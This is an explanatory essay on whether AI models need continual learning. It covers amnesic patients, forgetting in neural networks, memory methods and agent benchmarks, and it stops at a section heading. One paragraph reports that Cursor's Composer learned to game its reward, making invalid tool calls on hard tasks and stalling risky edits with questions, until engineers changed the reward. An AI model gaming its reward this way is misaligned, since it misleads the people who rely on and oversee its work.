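1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make many small improvements over months.
2. Models can't do this, and written notes are a poor substitute.
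3. So models can't do most whole jobs as well as people can, however good they are at separate tasks.

Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce the podcast, and rated them five out of ten at jobs like tidying transcripts and choosing clips. Patel was most bothered that they stayed at five. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs, but became good after Patel had rewritten each of those paragraphs. The model lost that improvement by the end of the session.

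To show why notes don't solve this, Patel imagines using them to teach the saxophone. A student who has never played makes one attempt, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next beginner reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails too, the teacher improves the notes for the student after him. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, an infinite line of students write the notes themselves. Patel thinks no text they could write would let the next student play well on the first try.

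That is surely right about saxophones, but the example is unfair to models in two ways. Playing an instrument is a bodily skill, and bodily skills are among the hardest to put into words. Also, every student in the queue is a beginner, whereas a model starts each session with everything it learned in training. A fairer comparison might be a professional saxophonist who has played for decades but can't remember last week's rehearsal with the band. A page of notes ("slower in the second verse, the singer always comes in late") would help that player a lot.

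It would only be a partial solution, though. Patel expects notes to work better in software engineering, where most of the relevant information is already text, but reports trouble even there. After the coding agent Claude Code summarised a long session to save space, it would often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it. A person who was there can often recall such a detail, even if it seemed unimportant at the time.

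Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives a better example than the saxophone. A biologist said that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train a model for. Patel agrees but says this misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and a working day contains a hundred such small tasks, many of which will be different the next day. Building a training pipeline for each task would not be worthwhile, whereas a new employee just needs someone to show them how to do it.

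Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the June 2025 essay that people and models differ in degree. People probably learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and in principle reinforcement learning could do the same for a model. Models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but both weaknesses were shrinking. Greenblatt also thought that a bit of extra training would fix Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. Greenblatt thought models were failing at most other useful tasks for different reasons, such as being confused.

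Another reply is that a long enough context window would make lasting changes unnecessary. Patel discusses this idea in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). Employers often say that new staff take six months to become productive, so perhaps a model could keep all six months in its context window. Patel doubts it, partly because of the memory this would take and partly because people improve by reducing their experience to a few intuitions and forgetting most of the rest, not by keeping a perfect transcript of every working day.

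Andrew Lampinen, who works on how people and neural networks learn, questions whether machines need continual learning just because people do. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), he says that it is important and that people are still much better at it, but that it is "not obviously a necessary feature" for reaching any particular goal with AI. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but the model may still find something new in that field. This seems right for any single goal that someone can state in advance. It is less convincing for a job, because some of a job's goals emerge only after the work has begun.

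### H.M. and Clive Wearing

People who can no longer form lasting memories but keep many of their other abilities offer a partial test of all three arguments. AI models are often compared to them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, for example, describes models' forgetting between sessions as a computational form of anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories after an injury.

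The best-studied patient is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. while he was alive. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville treated his severe epilepsy by removing the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the result in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957). In April 1955, H.M. scored 112 on a standard intelligence test, compared with 104 before the operation. On a memory scale where the average is 100, he scored 67. He thought it was March 1953. Once he started a new task, he could no longer recall the previous one, and at home he would do the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting better at them.

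He did get better at other things. In a test Milner reported in 1962, he traced the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which nearly everyone finds difficult at first. Over three days of practice he made far fewer mistakes, although he never remembered trying it before. In 1968 Suzanne Corkin found that he also improved at tasks such as keeping a stylus on a moving target, though he generally scored lower than other people. Years later he could draw the floor plan of a house he had moved to after the operation.

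Clive Wearing, a British conductor and expert on early music, lost his memory in 1985 when a virus infected his brain. In *Prisoner of Consciousness* (1995), the psychologist Barbara Wilson and Wearing's wife Deborah report that he constantly felt he had just woken up. He kept writing in his diary that he was now awake for the first time, and crossed out the earlier entries. Yet he could still sight-read, play the piano and conduct a choir. His case is harder to interpret than H.M.'s, because the infection also damaged some of his general knowledge.

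H.M.'s test score rose by eight points after he lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events in 1953, which is hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence requires such memory. The rise may only reflect fewer seizures. Wearing is more like the forgetful saxophonist, because he couldn't remember a rehearsal but could perform from sheet music. Someone who thinks frozen models are not intelligent can still point to several differences between these men and a model.

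Both men had learned for decades before their injuries, but a frozen model has also learned a great deal, from far more text than either of them could have read. Their earlier learning might show that intelligence has to come from learning, but it doesn't show that the learning has to continue.

A stronger point is that H.M. could still learn new movements, and his brain was presumably still changing in other ways, so he doesn't show that a person can be intelligent with no lasting learning at all. As far as anyone knows, no such person exists. A defender of the definitional argument could therefore claim only that intelligence requires *some* lasting learning. But then H.M.'s intelligence would depend on things like his progress at mirror drawing, which seems to have had nothing to do with how he answered questions on the intelligence test.

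The essay *Continual Learning* distinguishes between storing an experience and learning from it, which means becoming more capable as a result. H.M. could still learn a little, though he stored very little. With daily practice he might well have made some progress on the saxophone while insisting that he had never touched one. An AI agent with a folder of notes is almost the opposite in this respect. It can look up exactly what happened last Tuesday but is no more skilled for it, except insofar as reading about Tuesday helps. Even in people, then, "continual learning" covers abilities that can exist separately, so neither H.M. nor the agent can simply be said to have lost it.

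Both men also needed care for the rest of their lives, which supports Patel's view. H.M. lived with his parents and later in a nursing home. For a while he had a sheltered job that included mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays. In their 1968 follow-up study, Milner, Corkin and Hans-Lukas Teuber reported that he could not describe the job, the place where he did it or the route there. His measured intelligence was above average, but an intelligence test takes an hour or two and consists of short, separate problems, so it hardly measures what he had lost. A high score on such a test is poor evidence of how someone will manage over a month, and so is a model's score on an exam.

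An AI system would probably struggle less than H.M. did, though. He lost track of things within minutes if something distracted him, whereas a model can keep hundreds of pages in its context window. A harness can also make an agent read its notes at the start of every session, while H.M. would have needed someone to remind him that he had notes.

### How hard is the problem to solve?

If continual learning proves easy to add, the question of whether frozen models lack something essential will soon matter less in practice. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the dispute over how hard it is to add, as it stood in early 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it looked. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the same company, predicted a satisfying solution within 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member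 of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was much less impressed. Liu said that a system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data from experience, work out what problem it was facing, and absorb the results without overwriting what it already knew, and that nobody had demonstrated this. Liu thought the recent methods that had excited people probably just made models forget a little less.

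Amodei later made a different claim, telling the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that he was sceptical that continual learning was needed at all, though he added that nobody knows yet. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly wrote that scaling up existing systems would produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Evidence that continual learning is easy is not evidence that it is unnecessary, or vice versa. If someone invented an easy, reliable method, that would not show that models had never needed it.

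Sutton thinks continual learning is essential and is fairly optimistic about achieving it. He calls networks' tendency to lose old knowledge when they learn something new "totally curable" and hopes to have much better methods within a couple of years, though Javed thinks the cure would mean training a new model from scratch with different algorithms. Both sides have a commercial interest in the question, since Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, and Anthropic sells models that mostly don't.

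Patel has changed his mind the most, though not about the argument from work. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* replied that he put the date at the end of 2028, because AI systems would by then be speeding up the necessary research. Patel disagreed, and as late as December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher could work out how to build AGI while lacking learning abilities that children have.

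Patel now more or less accepts it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. He was impressed by how quickly models had come to solve famous problems in mathematics, and he thinks AI research is similar because much of it consists of well-defined problems with measurable results. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". If he is right on both counts, a system may need continual learning to edit videos for one particular podcast, but not to do the research that leads to systems with continual learning. That would be odd if lasting learning were part of intelligence, but it makes more sense if some kinds of work need learning on the job much more than others.

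Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a stricter standard. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and in 2025 he listed long-term memory among the things that models still lacked. He would presumably not count a system that couldn't form lasting memories. According to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), he now thinks AGI could arrive by 2028 or 2029, with several technical limits still to overcome.

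### Constitutive or enabling?

Only the argument from definition could make continual learning a constitutive requirement of intelligence, and it works only if "acquiring a skill" means acquiring it permanently. Chollet's definition doesn't include this condition, and the case of H.M. is a strong reason not to add it. Under a standard like Hassabis's, lasting learning is a constitutive requirement only for matching people. The big world argument and the argument from work support an enabling requirement. They give good reasons to expect a frozen system to do worse the longer it works in one place and the more that place differs from its training data, unless notes, a long context window or frequent retraining can compensate.

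## How much do current systems learn after training?

How much a model loses by having frozen weights depends on how well it can retain lessons in other ways. As of late 2026, most widely used language models keep the same weights until their developers release a new version. Between releases, the agents built on them rely on notes and long contexts. When researchers run the same agent with and without its past experience, the experience usually makes it faster and sometimes improves its results, but the gains are much smaller than the tasks allow.

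### Why developers freeze the weights

A neural network can keep training while people use it. Developers could adjust a model's weights after every conversation, but this could also affect everything else those weights do. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) report that simply continuing to train on new data usually has too large or too small an effect. Engineers more often discard the network and train a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

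One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. Researchers have known about it since 1989, and a model with only two weights can illustrate it. Suppose the model has weights $a$ and $b$, takes inputs $x$ and $y$, and outputs $ax + by$. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. In task B, $x$ is 1, $y$ is 0 and the right answer is 0. The weights $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ solve both tasks.

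Training changes each weight according to how much it affects the error. If both weights start at 0, training on task A raises them equally until $a = b = 1$, which gives the right answer. Training on task B then changes only $a$, because $y$ is 0 and $b$ has no effect on the output. Once $a$ reaches 0, the model gets task B right, but its answer to task A has dropped from 2 to 1. If training had kept switching between the two tasks, the weights would have settled at $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, and the model could have done both.

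Mixing old examples with new ones, which researchers call replay, is therefore a standard remedy, but the stock of old examples grows as the model learns more. Some theories of human memory give a similar role to the hippocampus, much of which H.M. lost. In these theories, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, and the rest of the brain then absorbs them slowly, mixed in with others.

Loss of plasticity is the opposite problem, in which old training makes new learning harder. Dohare and colleagues tested for it with ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. They paired up 1,000 categories to make about half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on one pair, tested it on other photographs from the same two categories, and then trained the same network on the next pair. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones and old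 pairs were never retested, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their scores were only slightly above those of a simple linear model, or below them.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained one network on 100 categories of image, five at a time, and compared it at each stage with a network trained from scratch. The earlier training improved accuracy at first but reduced it after 40 categories, and by the end the network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch. A simulated ant-like robot improved at walking for about 3 million time steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed on every attempt, although nothing in its surroundings had changed. Most of the units in its network had stopped responding, and its weights had kept growing.

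Dohare and colleagues prevented most of this loss of plasticity by continually resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values. So the loss isn't inherent in neural networks, though these experiments don't show that the method also protects old knowledge.

Even with a perfect training method, developers would still have some reasons to freeze a model's weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* mentions privacy, the risk that someone deliberately feeds the model bad data, and the need to be able to undo an update. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models also assume that the model stays the same.

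### Have larger models solved the problem?

Andrew Lampinen thinks the older research focused on what turned out to be the wrong problems. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, he observes that this research mostly trained small networks on many tasks, whereas developers train a large language model in several very different stages, from web text to reinforcement learning. If each stage badly damaged what the model had learned in the one before, a chatbot would lose its general knowledge while learning to follow instructions, and the training would fail.

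Lampinen attributes this success largely to scale and pre-training. The changes that different tasks require overlap less in wider networks. Task B damaged task A in the example above because both tasks used $a$, and a model with billions of weights has more room to use different weights for different tasks. Models pre-trained on a lot of data also forget less than models that start from scratch. Some apparent forgetting is superficial, since the inner layers often still contain the old information and retraining the output layers can recover it.

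This is good evidence that experts can limit forgetting when they control the training data. One user's correction is much harder to learn from, because it may be only a sentence or two on a single subject. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to that case by teaching a language model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. With ordinary training, the model's score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. The model was small by current standards, with 1.3 billion weights, so a larger one might have forgotten less. But the narrow data seems to matter too, since ordinary training worked much better when the model learned from varied rewrites of whole documents.

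Lampinen now considers cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next one easier, the weakest point. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts will pick up another one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently or reliably as one might hope. Nobody has a general method for carrying what a model learns in one context window into later work.

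### Where an agent can keep a correction

Suppose a coding agent tells a shop's owner that a pair of headphones costs $7,999. The owner explains that the database stores electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars. The agent could keep this lesson in several places, which *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) divides into two groups:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

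Here $\theta_n$ stands for the model's weights, $s_n$ for everything the agent keeps outside them, $e_n$ for the new experience, and $U_n$ for the procedure that updates the agent. When the weights are frozen, only $s$ can change.

The correction enters the context window as soon as the owner types it. The model can apply it quite flexibly, for example by converting the prices in a sales total or pointing out that last month's report made the same mistake. But it is lost when the session ends, or earlier if the harness summarises the conversation and leaves the correction out.

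The agent can also write the correction in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session, such as CLAUDE.md in Claude Code. Longer "skill files" hold procedures, such as the steps for preparing a monthly report. A written note lasts until someone deletes it, people can read and correct it, and it still works if the shop switches to another model. How far it generalises depends on the wording and on the model that reads it. A note that electronics prices are in cents may not prompt the agent to check whether electronics *refunds* are also in cents. The note can also become false. If the owner later converts everything to dollars, an agent that trusts its old note will report that the headphones cost 80 cents.

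Cached activations are a less familiar option. As a model reads a text, it computes numbers for each piece and uses them in later steps. Software can save these numbers so that the model doesn't have to process the text again. Researchers have also found ways to compress them, which could let an agent keep the shop's entire database manual at a fraction of the usual size. According to Lampinen, compressed caches from different collections of documents can sometimes be combined. A cache may preserve details that a written summary would drop, but the owner can't read it to check for mistakes, and it will generally be useless to a model with different weights.

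If the correction goes into the weights, it takes up no room in the context window and no one has to remember to load it. It might also change how the model approaches databases in general, for better or worse.

### Getting the correction into the weights

Lin and colleagues try to limit the damage by changing very few weights. They replace one layer of the model with a table of a million memory slots, of which each piece of text uses only a small number. Some slots do general work, such as helping with grammar, so changing them would harm everything. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. Each slot $i$ gets a score:

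$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \times \log \frac{N+1}{n(i)+1}$$

The first factor is the slot's share of all memory uses on the new text. $N$ is the number of batches of ordinary text in the comparison, here 1,000, and $n(i)$ is how many of those batches use the slot. A slot that gets 1% of the uses on the new text and is never used on ordinary text scores $0.01 \times \log 1001$, or about 0.07. If a slot gets 5% of the uses but every ordinary batch also uses it, its score is $0.05 \times \log 1 = 0$, so training does not change it.

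In the trivia experiment, training changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step. The model learned the new facts at least as well as with ordinary training. Its score on the separate questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% for ordinary training and 71% for LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing pretrained models and also finds little forgetting. These results are encouraging for learning facts like the one about headphones, but they are weaker evidence about learning habits, such as checking the units before adding up any column of prices.

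Another method, context distillation, copies the effect of a context into the weights. The model with the correction in its context window acts as the teacher, and the same model without the correction is the student. Training adjusts the student's weights to make its predictions match the teacher's:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid c, x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

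In this formula, $c$ is the correction, $x$ is a question, and each $p$ gives the probabilities of possible answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is 0 when they match. The choice of questions largely determines what the model learns. If the questions never indicate which shop they are about, the model could learn to treat every shop's electronics prices as cents. Lampinen considers distillation a promising way to move skills into the weights, but doubts that developers could do it for every context.

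Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, already updates its widely used coding model, Composer, from users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from people's work with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. In a comparison on real users of Composer 1.5, the method increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

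These improvements are modest, and Javed's worry about the shared version applies to them too. The shop owner's complaint might make Composer slightly more likely to check units, but it probably wouldn't teach the model how this shop stores its prices. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would help more.

Composer has also learned unwanted behavior. Cursor used to discard examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward. As with ordinary retraining, staff still had to decide which learned behaviors the model should keep.

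Cursor seems to be an exception among makers of widely used language models. It first used the method on Tab, its code-completion model. But Cursor may sometimes start over. According to its *Composer 2.5*, that model has the same starting point as Composer 2, an open model called Kimi K2.5. If training did restart from there, Cursor would have had to train in again anything Composer 2 had learned from its users. Transformer explains that when Claude remembers something about a user, it is looking up stored chat information in a separate database. Gradient Flow expects memories and revised instructions to become common well before routine changes to weights, because they are cheaper and easier to inspect and reverse.

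A more radical approach would remove the sharp division between weights and context. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the parts of a standard language model work at only two speeds. Its attention layers respond to every new piece of text, while its feedforward layers, which hold long-term knowledge, never change after training. The paper proposes a range of speeds in between, so that some layers adapt quickly and soon forget, while others change rarely and remember for longer. In principle, the shop owner's correction could affect a fast layer at once and gradually reach slower ones.

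Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope on this principle and report promising results, including in learning new languages and answering questions about unfamiliar documents. Hope is still far from a commercial product. According to *HOPE*, an unofficial reproduction with about 31 million weights, no official code or weights exist.

### Do agents get better with experience?

Many tests of AI memory ask whether a system can recall something from an earlier conversation. An agent could pass such a test by repeating that electronics prices are in cents, and still get the next sales total wrong. A series of unrelated problems wouldn't be a much better test. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) points out that solving one competition problem may teach an agent nothing useful for the next.

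Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore designed series of problems with something in common that a system can discover only by working on them. Each system goes through a series twice, once keeping its experience and once starting afresh for every problem. The benefit of experience, as a share of the improvement that was possible, is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{r}_{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{reset}}}$$

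where each $\bar{r}$ is an average score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. If an agent scores 40 out of 100 with resets and 55 without them, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

The tests cover six fields, including software, sales forecasting and poker. The headphones example is adapted from the database test, where electronics prices are in cents and all others are in dollars. The agent answers 40 questions about a confusingly labelled database and scores higher if it makes fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

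The table shows the average gain across all six fields for two of the models, as a percentage.

| What carries experience forward | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| A coding agent's harness (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9 | 14.6 |
| Notes that the model writes for itself | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically | not tested | 20.2 |
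| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | not tested | 8.6 |

The best result in the study was 25.4%, so experience helps, but the systems still miss most of the possible improvement. Keeping everything in the context window worked better than having the model write notes, which fits Patel's complaint that summaries leave out the important part. But each series had at most 90 problems, and Asawa thinks longer series might expose the limits of this simple approach.

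Some of the failures had little to do with storage. One agent forecast sales that were too high, overcorrected, and then went back to its first mistake instead of trying something in between. Another dismissed useful notes on earlier medical studies because it wrongly decided they applied to a different kind of study.

Newer models show a similar pattern in research work. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents short series of related machine-learning projects, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks. Each agent usually had 30 minutes per project, and either continued its earlier session or started a new one. A quarter of the way through a project, agents that continued a session were ahead by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished with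 clearly better solutions when it continued a session, by 7.6 points, while the stronger Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did slightly worse.

Most of the advantage came from producing a first working solution sooner, and in some cases from that solution being better. After that, the experienced agents were no better at improving their solutions. They seemed to have become more familiar with their working environment but not more skilled. This is roughly what one would expect if cumulative learning is the weak point. However, half-hour projects give an agent little chance to develop new skills, and the best agents already scored about 80 without any experience.

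Qin and colleagues also tested the effect of notes separately, on a series about energy systems. Each project began in a new session, and the agent received its own notes from earlier projects in the series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. The relevant notes changed how agents worked but did not consistently lead to better final results than the unrelated ones. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 kept using a weaker type of model because its notes were very specific.

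A low score on a long series of tasks doesn't by itself show that an agent fails to learn. *Continual Learning Exam* contains 120 series of five professional assignments, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23% of the series, even with feedback and a second attempt. These scores are weak evidence about learning because nobody ran the same agent with its memory reset. *Continual Learning Exam* says this comparison is still needed. Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments and between 66% and 85% of those it reached at each later stage. Much of the drop from 86% on first assignments to 23% on full series occurs because one failed assignment ends the series.

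### Are an agent's notes its own learning?

Hendrycks and colleagues would call a folder of notes a contortion that makes up for missing memory. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers viewed a person's notes more favorably in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for her.

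They don't extend this to everything a person could look up. Otto's notebook qualifies because he uses it constantly, can easily find what he needs in it and automatically trusts what he reads there. They also consider requiring that he consciously accepted the information in the past, but are less sure about this condition.

An agent's notes can meet the first two conditions at least as well as Otto's notebook, because the harness can show them to the model before it does anything else. Transformer instead compares Claude to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body, and concludes that Claude can't really learn from its mistakes. But if Otto went to the wrong street and then corrected his notebook, he wouldn't make that mistake again. Similarly, if the coding agent writes down the owner's correction and gets the price of the headphones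 right from then on, it seems fair to say that the *agent* has learned something, even though the model inside it hasn't changed.

The comparison is weaker on trust and authorship. Otto never doubts his notebook, whereas the agent in the medical test rejected correct notes. The shop's owner can also edit the agent's file, a hundred sessions can read it at once, and an attacker might add a line. If Otto's neighbours wrote half of his notebook, it would be harder to count it as part of his mind. A file of instructions from the owner is more like a staff handbook than a memory, so the notes that an agent writes from its own experience are the best candidates for its own learning.

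Clark and Chalmers's example is also about a belief, and an address works equally well on paper and in the head. Skills are harder to write down, which was Patel's point about the saxophone. This may partly explain why experience helped the research agents start faster but did not make them better at improving their solutions. Otto can keep instructions for riding a bicycle in his notebook, but he still has to do the riding himself. The agent has an advantage here, because it can save a working program that converts the prices and run it the next day.

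## Does intelligence need a sense of time, and do current systems have one?

A note can remind an agent that a shop stores its electronics prices in cents, but the agent can't judge whether the note is still likely to be true without some idea of its age. A person in the same job would usually have a rough idea, because people have a sense of time. That phrase covers at least four abilities. Someone who wakes from a nap on a train uses all of them:

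- *Knowing the date.* The passenger knows that it is Friday.
- *Putting events in order.* They remember buying a coffee, then boarding, then falling asleep.
- *Tracking elapsed time.* They feel that they slept for about half an hour, so they may have missed their stop.
- *Experiencing a present that runs from past to future.* They hear "the next station is York" as one sentence in progress, not as a series of unrelated sounds.

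Language models are fairly good at the first two. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which models did well on explicit questions about time. But a model can learn today's date only from its input. If the date is missing, the model may treat the end of its training as the present, as Claude did when Cook asked about the Jacobian conjecture. A line giving the date would at least have indicated that there might be news. The last two abilities raise harder questions.

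### A present that includes the past

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of experience from the inside), thought that every moment of experience has three parts. The primal impression is what a person hears or sees right now, retention keeps hold of what has just passed, and protention anticipates what is about to come. When the passenger hears the word "York", they still retain "the next station is" and expect the sentence to end. *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (2022) describes retention as a "still living" preservation of what has just passed, and points out that neither retention nor protention requires focused attention. Hearing one sound and then another isn't enough to hear one *followed by* the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) gives the example of someone who hears the musical notes C and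 D. If the two experiences are entirely separate, the person has not experienced the change from C to D.

William James similarly described the present as a saddle on which we sit and look "in two directions into time", a description quoted in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025). Without such a present, James thought, consciousness would be like the spark of a glow-worm, lighting one point and leaving everything else dark. He conceded that such a creature might talk sensibly while "unaware of any word except the one just on our lips", but doubted that it could have a highly developed practical life. His doubt concerns what the creature could do, so it matters for intelligence as well as consciousness.

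A language model looks at first like such a glow-worm. It produces text one token at a time, each from a separate computation. As Shanahan points out, an operator could suspend the process after any token, for a second or for a year, without changing the output. In this sense a model is a sequence of steps with no duration between them. Nobody can pause a brain like that, and even if they could, the world would keep changing during the pause, so a cook stopped halfway through making dinner would find that the pan had boiled over.

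Shanahan nevertheless thinks we should resist the glow-worm picture. Each step draws on the context window, which contains the conversation so far, and the purpose of each step is to predict what comes next. So both what has just passed and what may come next can affect every token. This seems to answer James's practical worry, because a model writing the last word of a sentence has access to the first.

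It is less clear that this amounts to retention in Husserl's sense. Retentions fade, whereas a sentence from a hundred pages earlier can sit in the context window word for word, so the model's access to its past may be more like rereading a transcript than listening. Philosophers also disagree about what an experience of change requires. The retentional view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, holds that a momentary state can be enough if it represents the recent past, so pauses between steps might not matter. The extensional view holds that the experience itself has to stretch over time, and it is hard to say what a year's pause in the middle would do to it. But this dispute is about consciousness. Two systems that use the same information about the last few seconds in the same way will perform equally well, whether or not either experiences anything.

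### Planning over time

Michael Bratman's account of agency gives time a more practical role. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argues that people can't think everything through when they act, so they settle some matters in advance. Suppose someone decides on Monday to visit York on Friday. The decision rules out lunch in Leeds that day and gives them a reason to buy a ticket by Thursday, but leaves open which train to take. They also won't keep reconsidering the trip unless something changes. Plans like this let people coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later.

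Bratman doesn't claim that every agent is a planner. A cat can stalk a bird without planning days ahead. A system that couldn't plan would lack something central to human agency, but it might still be a simpler kind of agent.

Planning also depends mostly on the first two abilities, plus some way to store the plan until it's due. An agent with a task list and a calendar has all of this. But something must still start the agent at the scheduled time, because a model that isn't running can't detect that a deadline has arrived. People have a milder version of this problem, which is why they set alarms.

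### K.C., who could not picture tomorrow

If intelligence or agency needed a rich sense of time, people who lost part of theirs should lose much of their ability to think and choose. The best-documented case is K.C., a Canadian man whose 1981 motorcycle accident destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides of the brain. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, his general intellect, language and working memory were intact, but he could not relive any event from his past or imagine one in his future. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. was silent for 15 seconds, then said he didn't know and described his state of mind as "Blank, I guess".

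Some researchers infer from remarks like this that such patients are stuck in the present. For example, *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* argues that amnesic patients who don't invent false memories have lost "temporal consciousness" altogether. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) argue in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* that this mistakes the loss of one ability for the loss of several. K.C. could explain that the future consists of events that haven't happened yet, that nobody can change the past, and that a future event won't stay in the future "because time moves on". He put 10 of 15 events from his life in the right order, and four of the five he misplaced were events he didn't know about.

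K.C.'s choices also took account of the future. In one test, he chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, with delays of up to ten years. Delay reduced the value of a reward for him about as much as it did for 18 people without brain damage. He neither always took the early reward, as would be expected of someone who could consider only the present, nor always took the larger one, as would be expected of someone with no grasp of time. He also showed the Allais effect, in which people give extra weight to a gain that is certain. Some theorists explain this effect by the wish to avoid later regret.

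These results count strongly against the idea that reasoning about the future requires picturing it. But K.C. had learned how time works long before his accident, so his case doesn't show that anyone could learn it without ever having had memories of their own life. He also placed past events too close to the present and thought he was about ten years younger than he was. On Bratman's account, K.C. lacked something important, because he cared about the future but could not report any plan for tomorrow. A diary might have helped him with that more than a better sense of duration would.

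Other patients seem to lose part of the fourth ability. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes people with severe amnesia who, like Clive Wearing, kept feeling that they had just woken up. One said, "I feel like I'm re-existing today". The three patients scored 3, 0 and 1 out of 5 on questions about the date. Yet they were alert and articulate, and two of them found the feeling odd, which suggests that they could still reflect on it. They could follow a question and finish a sentence, so unlike James's glow-worms, they must have kept hold of the last few seconds, but they had lost the connection between one minute and the next.

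### Michel Siffre, who lost track of a month

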